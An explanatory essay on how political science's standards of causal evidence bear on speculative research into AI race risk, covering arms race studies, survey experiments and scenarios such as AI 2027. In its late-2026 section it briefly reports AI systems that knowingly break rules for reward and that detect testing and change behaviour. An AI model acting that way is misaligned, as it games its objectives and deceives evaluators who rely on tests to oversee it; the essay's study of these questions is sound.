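# Empirical political science and speculative AI risk research: disputes over method

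## What is the disagreement about, and how did it arise?

Many political scientists expect a causal claim to rest on a dataset, historical cases, or a research design that isolates the effect of one factor. Research on extreme risks from artificial intelligence (AI) is speculative, in the neutral sense that it concerns events that have not happened, and the people who do it often reason from scenarios, mathematical models and experts' estimates. Both groups now study competition between states over AI, and they disagree about which arguments about it to believe.

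### One question, two kinds of answer

Would a race between the United States and China to build advanced AI make a catastrophe more likely? In a technology race, actors compete to develop a technology first, and their haste may reduce safety. In *AI Governance*, an early research agenda for the subject, Dafoe (2018) traced the danger to the size of the gains from being ahead. When a lead is worth a great deal, actors will sacrifice other things to get it, including caution.

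A political scientist would begin by looking for several races, some rivalries without a race, and some variation in how they ended. The closest existing literature is a long argument about arms races and war. Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined serious disputes between major powers and found that 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Diehl's 1983 reply, which has the same main title, criticised Wallace's coding and his index of arms races and tried to replicate the result. One of Diehl's reanalyses found war in 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and 9 of 73 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested the rival measures on the rival sets of disputes and found a positive relationship between arms races and war in every combination, though a much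 weaker one than Wallace's. In one comparison, 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of 204 without.

Eighteen years of work had produced a fairly secure correlation between arms races and war. That correlation could exist even if arms races don't cause wars, since states that expect to fight have good reason to arm. Establishing cause requires what political scientists call causal identification, which means showing that data plus stated assumptions isolate the effect of one thing on another.

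The position is much worse for AI. There has been no AI catastrophe, so the outcome does not vary, and there is only one rivalry of the relevant size. The arms race studies do not fill the gap because they concern whether disputes turn into wars, which is a different question from whether hurried developers build machines they cannot control.

An AI risk researcher would offer other things, such as a scenario, which is a connected account of how events could unfold. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in 2025, in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese one, DeepCent. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, fear of falling behind drives the rapid development in the story. *AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", and states that its goal is predictive accuracy. The same people wrote both endings, so the difference between them reflects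 what those people already believed about racing, even though the pair looks a little like the political scientist's comparison of a world with a race and one without.

The researcher might also offer a formal model, a mathematical account of actors, choices and payoffs from which conclusions follow. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competition between AI laboratories rather than states. It puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if the laboratories race and 5.8% if they follow a common rule. The 75% is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. If the assumption is 25% instead, the probabilities become 25% and 3.8%, and the benefit of coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Coordination helps in both versions, but how much it helps depends heavily on a number that no one has measured.

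Finally, some researchers estimate the risks directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025. On average, the panel gave a 16.6% probability that competitive "race" dynamics would lead to catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not real-world frequencies. Their threshold for catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, is also lower than a reader might guess.

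That threshold falls well short of an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Other causes have produced financial losses of $100 billion before, and scholars could study an AI disaster of that size afterwards, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. Requiring researchers to wait for cases would therefore, in effect, prevent them from studying this kind of risk at all. The political scientist can reasonably reply that other material does not become evidence just because evidence is impossible to get.

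*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) shows how the argument tends to go. It quotes James Fearon, a political scientist best known for his work on why states go to war, who asks how anyone can constructively define superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if by hypothesis nobody can currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They are right, but this only removes a reason for thinking the threat unlikely. To argue that it is likely, they turn to arguments about how AI systems acquire goals and to a survey of AI researchers.

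### How AI risk reached international relations

For some years, political scientists could leave the dispute over AI risk to others. Faulty machines were a problem for engineers, while malicious users were a problem for the police and people who already worried about dangerous biology. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division into accidents and misuse was incomplete because both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain, the system that failed or the person who abused it. They wanted to look further back, at the incentives and competition that made such failures and abuses likely.

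Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this a structural perspective. Structural risk arises from incentives and competition among actors, with no single accident or misuse to blame. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons. The railways worked as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also compared the problem to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set it off.

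AI and the situation in which it is developed influence each other. AI can change the situation in which states act, for instance by making it easier to find an enemy's missile submarines, so that a government fearing for its deterrent feels pressure to escalate early in a crisis. The situation can also change how people build AI. The example given was the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash fits both the accident and structural categories, and there is no obvious way to measure how much of it belongs to each.

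A legislature or regulator can change such incentives for everyone within a country at once, but no overarching authority can do so between countries. Much of international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another, starts from that absence, which is why the structural argument made AI risk a subject the field could study. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage. Scholars of arms races and security dilemmas know that reasoning well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ended their article by asking social scientists and historians to join the work, and complained that most of them, outside economics, had been slow to pay attention.

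Structural claims about AI risk are hard to support with evidence. A claim about an accident or a misuse can often rest on many similar cases, such as car crashes or frauds. A structural claim compares the actual world with one in which incentives were different, and there are few international systems to study. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still debate how much railways mattered to the outbreak of war in 1914. Since a century of research has not settled that question, it is unclear what standard of evidence a claim about a future AI race could be expected to meet.

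### Dafoe's agenda, and Dafoe

The year before that article, Allan Dafoe had outlined a possible field of such research. The Centre for the Governance of AI, part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published his agenda in August 2018. AI governance is the study and practice of the norms, policies and institutions that shape AI. In 2018 Dafoe emphasised study and the future, describing a field that asks how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems. In *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) used the term for the norms and institutions as well as the research.

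The agenda's first disclaimer is that it focuses on extreme risks. Dafoe added that this focus need not imply that extreme risks are probable, or even that they are the most important ones. He concentrated on risks more than opportunities partly because risks are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are less likely to deal with them. He said he put extreme risks ahead of smaller ones because his audience of scholars, policymakers and philanthropists already gave priority to extreme stakes. Many of them were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A political science journal has a different audience, so its reviewers would have asked for a different opening.

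Dafoe's introduction begins with a hypothetical in which, a year from now, a leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push could produce superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months. These domains might include cyber-operations, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research itself. Dafoe asked what governments, companies and the public would then wish they already knew. He saw preparing for that situation, and for the other high-stakes consequences of advanced AI, as the AI governance problem. The hypothetical was meant to help choose research questions, not to provide a testable hypothesis. Dafoe also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave roughly a 10% chance of AI better than humans at all tasks within a decade, but he warned in a footnote against treating those forecasts as especially reliable.

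He divided the research into three clusters:

- The *technical landscape* covers what AI could do, how fast it might improve, and how hard it is to make safe.
- *AI politics* covers how firms, governments and publics pursue their interests, including whether states will race.
- *AI ideal governance* asks what institutions people would build if they could cooperate.

Much of Dafoe's middle cluster would look familiar to a political scientist. Two of the four sources of catastrophe he listed were entrenched totalitarianism and war between great powers. The other two were AI systems that do not share human values and a slow erosion of values under competition. On races, he asked whether a smaller lead makes a race more dangerous and what could be learned from nuclear weapons, patent races and electrification. He also asked where each analogy fails.

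Some researchers faced the conflict between the two standards in their own careers. The speaker's note for Dafoe's *Governing the AI Revolution*, a talk at Stanford in January 2018, describes an assistant professor at Yale who had studied the causes of the liberal peace (roughly, the rarity of war between liberal states) and the role of reputation and honour as motives for war. It adds that he developed methods for "more transparent, credible causal inference". He had helped raise the standard of evidence that speculative work on AI could not meet, so he knew what he was asking his discipline to accept. Zwetsloot, his co-author in 2019, was then a doctoral student in political science at Yale.

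In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, Dafoe said he had followed AI since his undergraduate years but turned to great-power politics, planning to return to AI once he had tenure. He used to reassure friends that there was still time because machines could not beat people at the board game Go. In 2016 the company DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which could beat them, and he decided not to wait for tenure.

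He acknowledged that it is hard to be quantitative about the future or to run experiments on it. Nobody has observed an explosion in machine intelligence, and there are no other civilisations to count, so researchers can't calculate how often one occurs. He concluded that the question, not the method, should guide research, and that scholars should look "where we thought we dropped the keys, not where the lamplight is". He still kept some empirical habits, remarking that the failed attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after 1945 had not been a clean natural experiment.

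He reported that almost all the political scientists he spoke to thought the project important, and that their difficulty was with how to do it. This is weak evidence about the discipline, because people may be polite to a colleague's face. His advice to students is more telling evidence, since he suggested that they present AI as an instance of something their departments already recognised, such as dual-use technology. He said that supervisors were sympathetic if the framing fitted an existing scholarly vocabulary. He returned to the subject in a 2020 essay on how AI governance research has an impact.

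Political scientists did study AI, but mostly in forms they could observe. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) judged that political science and international relations had concentrated more on applications of AI than on its emerging global regulation. They cited Dafoe's agenda on the danger of AI races, but they proposed instead to describe and explain the rules that now exist and to judge them by standards such as democracy and justice. These rules can be counted, and the article reports 154 regulatory initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 by international organisations. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues still found that scholars of international relations had looked overwhelmingly at narrow AI, which is confined to particular tasks. Both groups were proposing new agendas and so had some incentive to find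 a gap, but they were looking for different gaps and gave compatible descriptions of the field.

### What scholars can observe in late 2026

In 2018, Dafoe asked how far policymakers invoke the logic of a race. In the United States, they now do so openly. Rendall and colleagues cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans). They also quote President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. However, they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the two countries may not be pursuing the same goal.

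There are also records of cooperation between the US and China. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of their agenda. The two governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement also included a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On 11 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

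The technology has also moved towards Dafoe's hypothetical. AI agents now do much of the programming that goes into new AI systems, so researchers can try to measure whether AI speeds up its own development. Dafoe listed persuasion as a strategic domain, and Rendall and colleagues cite 2026 research that found AI systems out-persuade expert humans. They also point to systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and to others that can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. Such changes are a problem for anyone who hopes that better testing will replace speculation, because behaviour in a test may then be a poor guide to behaviour outside it.

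No one has yet observed superintelligence, a lasting loss of human control over it, or the effect of racing on the chance of either. Scholars can date the dialogue, compare what the two governments said about it and, in time, find out whether anyone used the incident channel. To learn whether the dialogue made a catastrophe less likely, they would need to know what would have happened if Trump and Xi had not agreed to talk.

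## What counts as good evidence in political science, and which AI questions can meet that standard?

Because Trump and Xi agreed to talk, nobody can observe what would have happened in autumn 2026 if they had not. Political scientists face the same difficulty with every causal question, however small, and they have a notation for specifying exactly which outcome is unobserved.

### The missing outcome

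Take a unit i, such as a voter, a company or a state, and a treatment that it may or may not receive. Y_i(1) is the outcome if the unit receives the treatment, and Y_i(0) is the outcome if it does not. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference between these two potential outcomes:

Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Only one of the two potential outcomes ever happens. If a country starts to license its AI laboratories, researchers can record the outcome, Y_i(1). The outcome without licensing, Y_i(0), is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the supposed cause been absent or different. In *Taking the con out of conjoints and other musings*, a talk to European methodologists, Humphreys (2026) contrasted causal effects with things people have, such as beliefs and preferences. Researchers could in principle measure a belief, but they can't measure a causal effect directly even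 in principle, so they always have to infer it.

Researchers usually settle for an average effect across many units. The simplest estimate is the difference between the average outcomes of treated and untreated units, but that difference combines the treatment's effect with any gap that would have existed between the groups without it. Wallace's result on arms races has this weakness, because the states that armed may already have expected to fight. Causal identification means showing that this gap is zero or finding a way to subtract it.

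If a researcher randomly assigns the treatment, for example by tossing a coin for each unit, the treated and untreated groups differ beforehand only by chance, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The untreated group's average can then stand in for what the treated group's average would have been without treatment. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political scientists who run experiments, describes the difference between the two averages as the effect of the treatment plus some random noise.

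In a natural experiment, something outside the researcher's control, such as a draft lottery, a natural disaster or a sudden rule change, determines who is exposed to the cause being studied. The researcher has to argue that exposure was unrelated to other causes of the outcome, and readers have to decide whether they believe that argument.

Another design, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that one American state makes AI developers liable for harm while its neighbour does not. Serious incidents rise from 10 to 14 a year in the state with the new law and from 8 to 15 in the neighbouring state. The difference-in-differences estimate is (14 − 10) − (15 − 8) = −3, or three fewer incidents a year, whereas a before-and-after comparison of the first state alone would suggest that liability increased incidents. The estimate depends on the parallel trends assumption,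 which here means that incidents in the first state would also have risen by seven without the law. Nobody can check this directly, because it concerns the missing Y_i(0), but it is easier to believe if incidents in the two states had risen and fallen together for years before the law.

Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, call studies of these kinds design-based, because the causal claim rests on how units came to be treated. In a model-based study, the claim rests mainly on the assumptions of a statistical model. A typical one would relate wars to military spending, adjust for wealth and type of government, and treat the remaining association as causal. This is correct only if the adjustments cover everything relevant and the equation has the right form. Design-based assumptions can fail too, and Torreblanca and colleagues decline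 to rank the two approaches.

### How far the discipline has moved

The preference for design took hold in applied microeconomics in the early 1990s, after critics showed that regression results could change with small choices by the researcher and could differ sharply from experimental results on the same question. Many social scientists call this change a credibility revolution. To see how far it had spread in political science, Torreblanca and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to classify 91,632 articles published in 156 journals between 2003 and 2023. In test samples, the model matched human coders 98% of the time on whether a paper was quantitative but only 73% of the time on its research design, so the detailed figures are approximate.

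Among quantitative articles that try to explain something, design-based studies rose from 15% in 2003 to 40% in 2023, while model-based studies fell from 57% to 39%. Much of the rise came from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what respondents read and compare their answers. These made up 44% of design-based papers in 2023. Excluding them, the design-based share that year was 27%.

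These percentages exclude most political science, because 59% of the articles were qualitative, normative or formal. In international relations, 27% of articles in 2023 used quantitative methods, compared with 84% in American politics. Of the explanatory quantitative articles in international relations, 43% were design-based. If the explanatory share of quantitative articles is the same in international relations as in the whole discipline, about 9% of all articles the subfield published that year were design-based. A scholar who rejects work on AI races because it lacks a causal design is applying a standard that most published work in international relations doesn't meet either.

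The demand for design-based work is stronger at more prestigious journals and universities. Torreblanca and colleagues weighted articles by the influence of their journals and found that design-based work overtook model-based work in the top 20 journals in 2016, while model-based work still led in other journals in 2023. Among authors at the highest-ranked universities, about half of explanatory quantitative studies were design-based, and the share fell to roughly 28% by the fortieth rank.

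Design-based papers also receive more citations. After sixteen years, those published in 2007 had about fifteen more citations than model-based papers from the same year, and the 2011 papers reached a similar lead in eleven years. The gap seems to have stabilised since. Torreblanca and colleagues warn against attributing it to the method, since better-placed authors may choose these designs more often. If the method does bring more citations, that could also influence which topics scholars study.

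Other safeguards have spread less. By 2023 about 35% of experimental papers had a pre-analysis plan, which commits researchers to their tests before they see the results. About a fifth of non-experimental design-based papers reported a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. Torreblanca and colleagues conclude that political science has had a partial reform rather than a revolution. They add that they measured how scholars justify causal claims, which is not evidence that published findings are now more often correct.

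Only 240 of the 37,163 quantitative articles in the study, less than 1%, aimed mainly at prediction. Political scientists who referee for these journals have had few occasions to judge forecasts, which are a large part of what AI risk researchers produce.

In *Measuring the Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, Pepinsky objects that counting design-based papers understates the revolution's influence, because scholars who absorbed its lessons also learned when *not* to make a causal claim. His example is his own article on the 2013 Malaysian election, in which he examined how far ethnicity and urbanisation predict a district's vote without claiming to estimate a causal effect. He says he would never have written it that way without his training in design-based inference, yet a count of design-based papers would miss that influence. The objection seems right, but Torreblanca and colleagues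 have a partial answer. The share of quantitative papers that are openly descriptive has stayed flat, and model-based papers have made causal claims at about the same rate since 2010, so any retreat from causal language has been too small to show up in the totals. By Pepinsky's reasoning, a political scientist who looks at AI races and declines to estimate their effect may be applying the standard properly, though this is little help to an official who must decide what to do about them.

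Some critics of the trend within the discipline complain that a well-identified effect often applies only to a narrow group or setting. Others, whom Torreblanca and colleagues also cite, worry that scholars will neglect large, historically contingent processes such as democratisation and state formation because no good design exists for studying them. *Theory before method*, an article of July 2026 in the *International Political Science Review*, argues that the turn to causal identification increasingly marginalises qualitative and observational work, and makes the case for pluralism instead. That claim is too strong for the discipline as a whole, where quantitative papers of every kind were still slightly under half of the total in 2023, but it is fairer for explanatory quantitative work in the leading journals.

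### What surveys and experiments have found about AI

Research on public opinion about AI can easily meet this standard because researchers can survey many people and randomly assign what each of them reads. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe 2019) reports a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. YouGov selected respondents to match the adult population on characteristics such as age and education, and Zhang and Dafoe preregistered nearly all of their analysis. They found that 82% of Americans thought AI or robots needed careful management.

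The survey's full report, from the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), also covers machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave a 54% chance that such machines would exist by 2028. Of the respondents, 12% expected the long-run result to be extremely bad, possibly leading to human extinction, and 5% expected it to be extremely good. These figures are dated, since the survey predates the release of ChatGPT by more than four years. Later work is on a larger scale. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) uses an Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, conducted in January 2026, to examine whether attitudes to military AI follow from attitudes to AI in general.

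Good sampling doesn't guarantee that an answer means what it appears to mean. Zhang and Dafoe asked how important it was for governments and companies to manage each of 13 problems. Respondents rated critical failures of AI systems, described as killing 10% or more of all humans, as less important to manage than AI that might unintentionally act against its users' values, for example by physically harming people. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that respondents had discounted the worse outcome because it seemed less likely. That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the question measured each respondent's own mix of severity and probability.

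The same survey included an experiment on the US-China race. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some also read one of three short news articles, which urged the United States to stay ahead, warned that a race could lead to catastrophic war, or combined a similar warning with an appeal to common humanity. Respondents then said whether they agreed with investing more in military AI and with cooperating with China. Most of the messages had little effect, and only the plain warning about war reduced support for military investment. The Center for the Governance of AI reports this drop as 27% in one place and describes it as slight in another; a drop of 0.27 points on the answer scale would fit both descriptions. Views on the two policies were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so many Americans apparently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating.

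Critics of extreme-risk research often say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited participants on the recruitment platform Prolific, balanced the samples by gender and ideology, and allowed nobody to take part twice. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

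Three treatment groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not be mistaken for differences in content. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remain statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and a dash means the article reports no figure.

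| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
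| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted readers, the figures for immediate harm would be negative, but only one is. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The June experiment did not replicate this result. Working back from the June p-value gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible, but one as large as May's looks unlikely for that sample. The studies also differed, since half of the May participants were British and each May participant rated one statement of each kind, whereas the June participants rated all of them.

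In every group of the June experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely. They expected both kinds of harm to have a similar impact if they happened. The article's title is a little stronger than its results section, where Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction.

Hoes and Gilardi's result is good evidence about readers, but people who complain about distraction often mean something else. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the complaint into several causal claims. One is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. Each link needs its own evidence, and for the first, the paper suggests that ChatGPT may instead have caused both the investment and the worry. Hoes and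 Gilardi did not test these claims or set out to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reads their result as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write, goes further, citing the experiments and calling the distraction claim simply untrue. But a legislature with one afternoon for a hearing on AI could still spend it on extinction rather than bias, even if voters were as concerned about bias as before.

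### From the survey to the world

External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, places or conditions. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, tested it by comparing three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics at about the same time. In the surveys, information increased knowledge and changed attitudes. The real announcements had no discernible effect except among people who were exposed to them. Everyone in a survey has to read the message, whereas most people outside it never see it. Fetzer, in *On limitations to survey experiment research and attacks on academia*, points to a similar problem with climate messages, citing a recent paper by Nicholas Carnes and Geoffrey Henderson that identifies attention as a key barrier to using messages that had worked in experiments.

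A harder problem is that a survey experiment varies only the information people receive. Humphreys describes a chain that runs from a real feature of the world to information about it, then to beliefs, and finally to a judgement. He warns, for example, against confusing the effect of being reminded of violence with the effect of having lived through it. By the same logic, the 2018 experiment could show how a paragraph about an arms race changes opinions, but not how an actual arms race would affect opinions, let alone safety.

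Respondents also infer things the survey doesn't tell them. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that when a researcher calls a hypothetical country a democracy, respondents change their beliefs about where it is. Their answers may then reflect geography as well as democracy. Humphreys gives an artificial example in which a candidate's attribute has no influence on the candidate's quality but tends to occur alongside attributes that do. Depending on what else respondents learn about the candidate, the attribute's apparent effect is +0.25, −0.25 or zero. Each estimate is a correct answer to a slightly different question, and none of them, including the zero, shows that the attribute has no influence.

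Zhang and Dafoe, who helped draw attention to this problem, also ran the 2018 experiment on the arms race, so they presumably knew the method's weaknesses when they used it. But one suspicion about the method, that respondents guess what the researcher wants and oblige, has not held up. Mummolo and Peterson tested it in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, using five experimental designs and more than 12,000 participants, and found that telling people the purpose of the study did not change the results.

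*The hypothetical science* (2026), a September post on the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, argues more broadly that as survey experiments spread, scholars of international politics increasingly study how people respond to invented situations and no longer explain anything that happened. Its author had just attended the American Political Science Association's annual meeting, where three of the four papers on a panel about political violence were survey experiments. The post adds that most of the experiments presented at the meeting had found nothing. One conference is thin evidence, but the counts by Torreblanca and colleagues support the impression that survey experiments are common in the field. Excluding them lowers the design-based share in international relations by 14.5 percentage points in 2023.

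AI risk researchers hear much the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article that dismissed existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk". Ruling out hypotheticals would also rule out much of the most respected new work in international relations. Even leading experimentalists use them when they can't observe the event they need to study. Coppock, Green and Porter (2025), in *Americans Can Imagine Changing Partisan Affiliation*, first confirmed that ordinary campaign messages do not shift party loyalty. They then asked people to imagine extraordinary events, such as one party causing an economic collapse. In the versions that favoured the opposing party, 12% of partisans imagined switching.

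Such an experiment still differs from a scenario like *AI 2027*. Coppock and colleagues invented the economic collapse, but they collected answers from actual people, and their comparison could have come out differently. Scenario writers invent the outcome as well. A survey experiment can therefore establish an effect on what people say, while a scenario cannot.

### Where no design is available

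*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions for people who want to prevent the worst outcomes. Some are descriptive, such as the state of China's AI capabilities. Others are causal, such as which mechanisms could reduce racing between nations. The possible mechanisms it names include scientific collaboration on safety and demonstrations of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. A researcher could show such a demonstration to a random half of a group of officials and then ask both halves about racing. This experiment would meet the standard and show how the demonstration affected the officials' stated views, but it would not show whether two governments would then slow down or whether slowing down would prevent a disaster.

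Political scientists could also use the design-based methods to study AI rules within countries. There are many companies and American states to compare, their rules change at different times, and small incidents happen often enough to count. Such studies could show whether liability or inspection reduces ordinary accidents. Applying the findings to catastrophes would require an argument that large failures have the same causes as small ones.

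Estimating how an international AI race affects the chance of catastrophe is difficult for reasons beyond a shortage of data. No AI catastrophe has occurred, so the average number of catastrophes is zero both for racing states and for all others. The difference between them would be zero even if racing had made catastrophe far more likely.

There are also too few powerful states to test whether racing causes disaster. Suppose a lottery decided which states race. With two states, one of them racing, the lottery has only two possible outcomes, so if one state had a disaster, it would be the racing state half the time by chance alone. With six states, three of them racing, there are 20 possible draws, so a perfect match between racing and disaster would occur by chance once in 20 times. That just meets the conventional 5% threshold, but fewer than six states are at the frontier of AI.

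Governments don't enter AI races by lottery. They race because they fear a rival or expect to win, and either motive might make them careless even without a race. Countries in a race also affect each other, and a large enough catastrophe would reach those that stayed out, so no country could then serve as an untreated comparison.

Even the treatment is hard to define. Rendall and colleagues treat the belief that the United States and China are already racing as a narrative, and whether it is true depends partly on what counts as a race. Humphreys similarly points out that a state that has been democratic for two centuries has received a different treatment from one that held its first election last year, although both are called democracies. The word "race" covers at least as wide a range, from rival subsidies for chip factories to a secret military programme.

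### What a record without disasters can show

A run of years without an event is still evidence about how often the event happens. Suppose that the chance of a disaster is p each year and that years are independent. The probability of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the annual risk were any higher than this figure, a clean record of n years would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians treat the figure as a 95% upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. The record is also compatible with a risk of zero.

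Nuclear weapons provide the longest relevant record. No state has used one in war since August 1945, which gives eighty full calendar years from 1946 to 2025. With n = 80, the upper bound on the annual risk of use is about 3.7%. Even at that level, the risk compounds to a 95% chance of at least one use over the next eighty years. This follows from the method, which sets the bound at the annual risk that would leave a 5% chance of eighty years without use.

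Below the bound, the record does little to distinguish between quite different levels of risk. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of eighty years without nuclear use would have been 45%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 92%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of only about two, although the chance of nuclear use over eighty years is 55% at the higher figure and about 8% at the lower.

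Both of the calculation's assumptions are doubtful for nuclear weapons. Years are not independent, since one crisis can lead to another or frighten governments into building a hotline. Risk has also varied as arsenals, alliances and leaders have changed, and few historians would give 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, the same risk as 1995. If the risk varied but the years were otherwise independent, the calculation would still give an upper limit on the total risk that states ran in the past. Applying that limit to the next eighty years would require some further reason to expect them to resemble the last eighty.

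For AI, the bound is too loose to constrain much. The four years without a catastrophe since the release of ChatGPT are compatible with an annual risk of up to 53%. Counting from 2016, the year of AlphaGo, gives ten years and a bound of 26%. The assumption of constant risk is also much less plausible for AI than for nuclear weapons, because the systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not. This raises a problem of temporal validity, which is how far a finding from one period holds in a later one. Extinction risk is even harder to estimate this way, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinctions in it, however large the risk was. Even without these problems, researchers would need 299 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound below 1% a year.

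## How do AI risk researchers reason from scenarios, and how can a scenario be checked?

People who advise governments on AI can't wait 299 years for a clean record, so researchers often write scenarios instead. A scenario adds no observations, and its value depends on how people use it.

Some writers use scenarios to predict what will happen and when. Readers can check these predictions by waiting, provided the writers fixed the dates and measures beforehand. Others use scenarios to stress-test a plan. A navy that games out a blockade need not think the blockade likely, because its aim is to learn whether its plan would survive one. To check this kind of scenario, a reader can ask whether the situation is possible and whether some other plan would cope better. Scenarios can also suggest mechanisms that nobody had thought to study. A scenario used this way succeeds if it leads researchers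 to look for a mechanism and they find it by other means, even if nothing else in the story comes true.

Much criticism of AI scenarios applies one of these tests to a story written for another purpose. *AI 2027* is a difficult case because it has all of these purposes at once. Its writers aimed at predictive accuracy, compared their work to US military war games about a conflict over Taiwan, and hoped that working through a whole story would show them questions they had missed.

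### Scenarios in the study of international politics

Political scientists have scenarios of their own. *On the horizon* (Coward, Paterson and colleagues 2024), the introduction to an anniversary issue of the *Review of International Studies*, distinguished four ways of thinking about the future of global politics. Realists, who explain world politics by the distribution of power among states, looked for law-like regularities and hoped to predict from them. Planners in armed forces, governments and think tanks built forecasts and scenarios, a practice that grew out of Cold War strategy. Utopian thinkers described an ideal that could guide action now, and some activists tried to live out part of their ideal in advance. AI risk research draws mainly on the planners, though Dafoe's "ideal governance" cluster is somewhat utopian.

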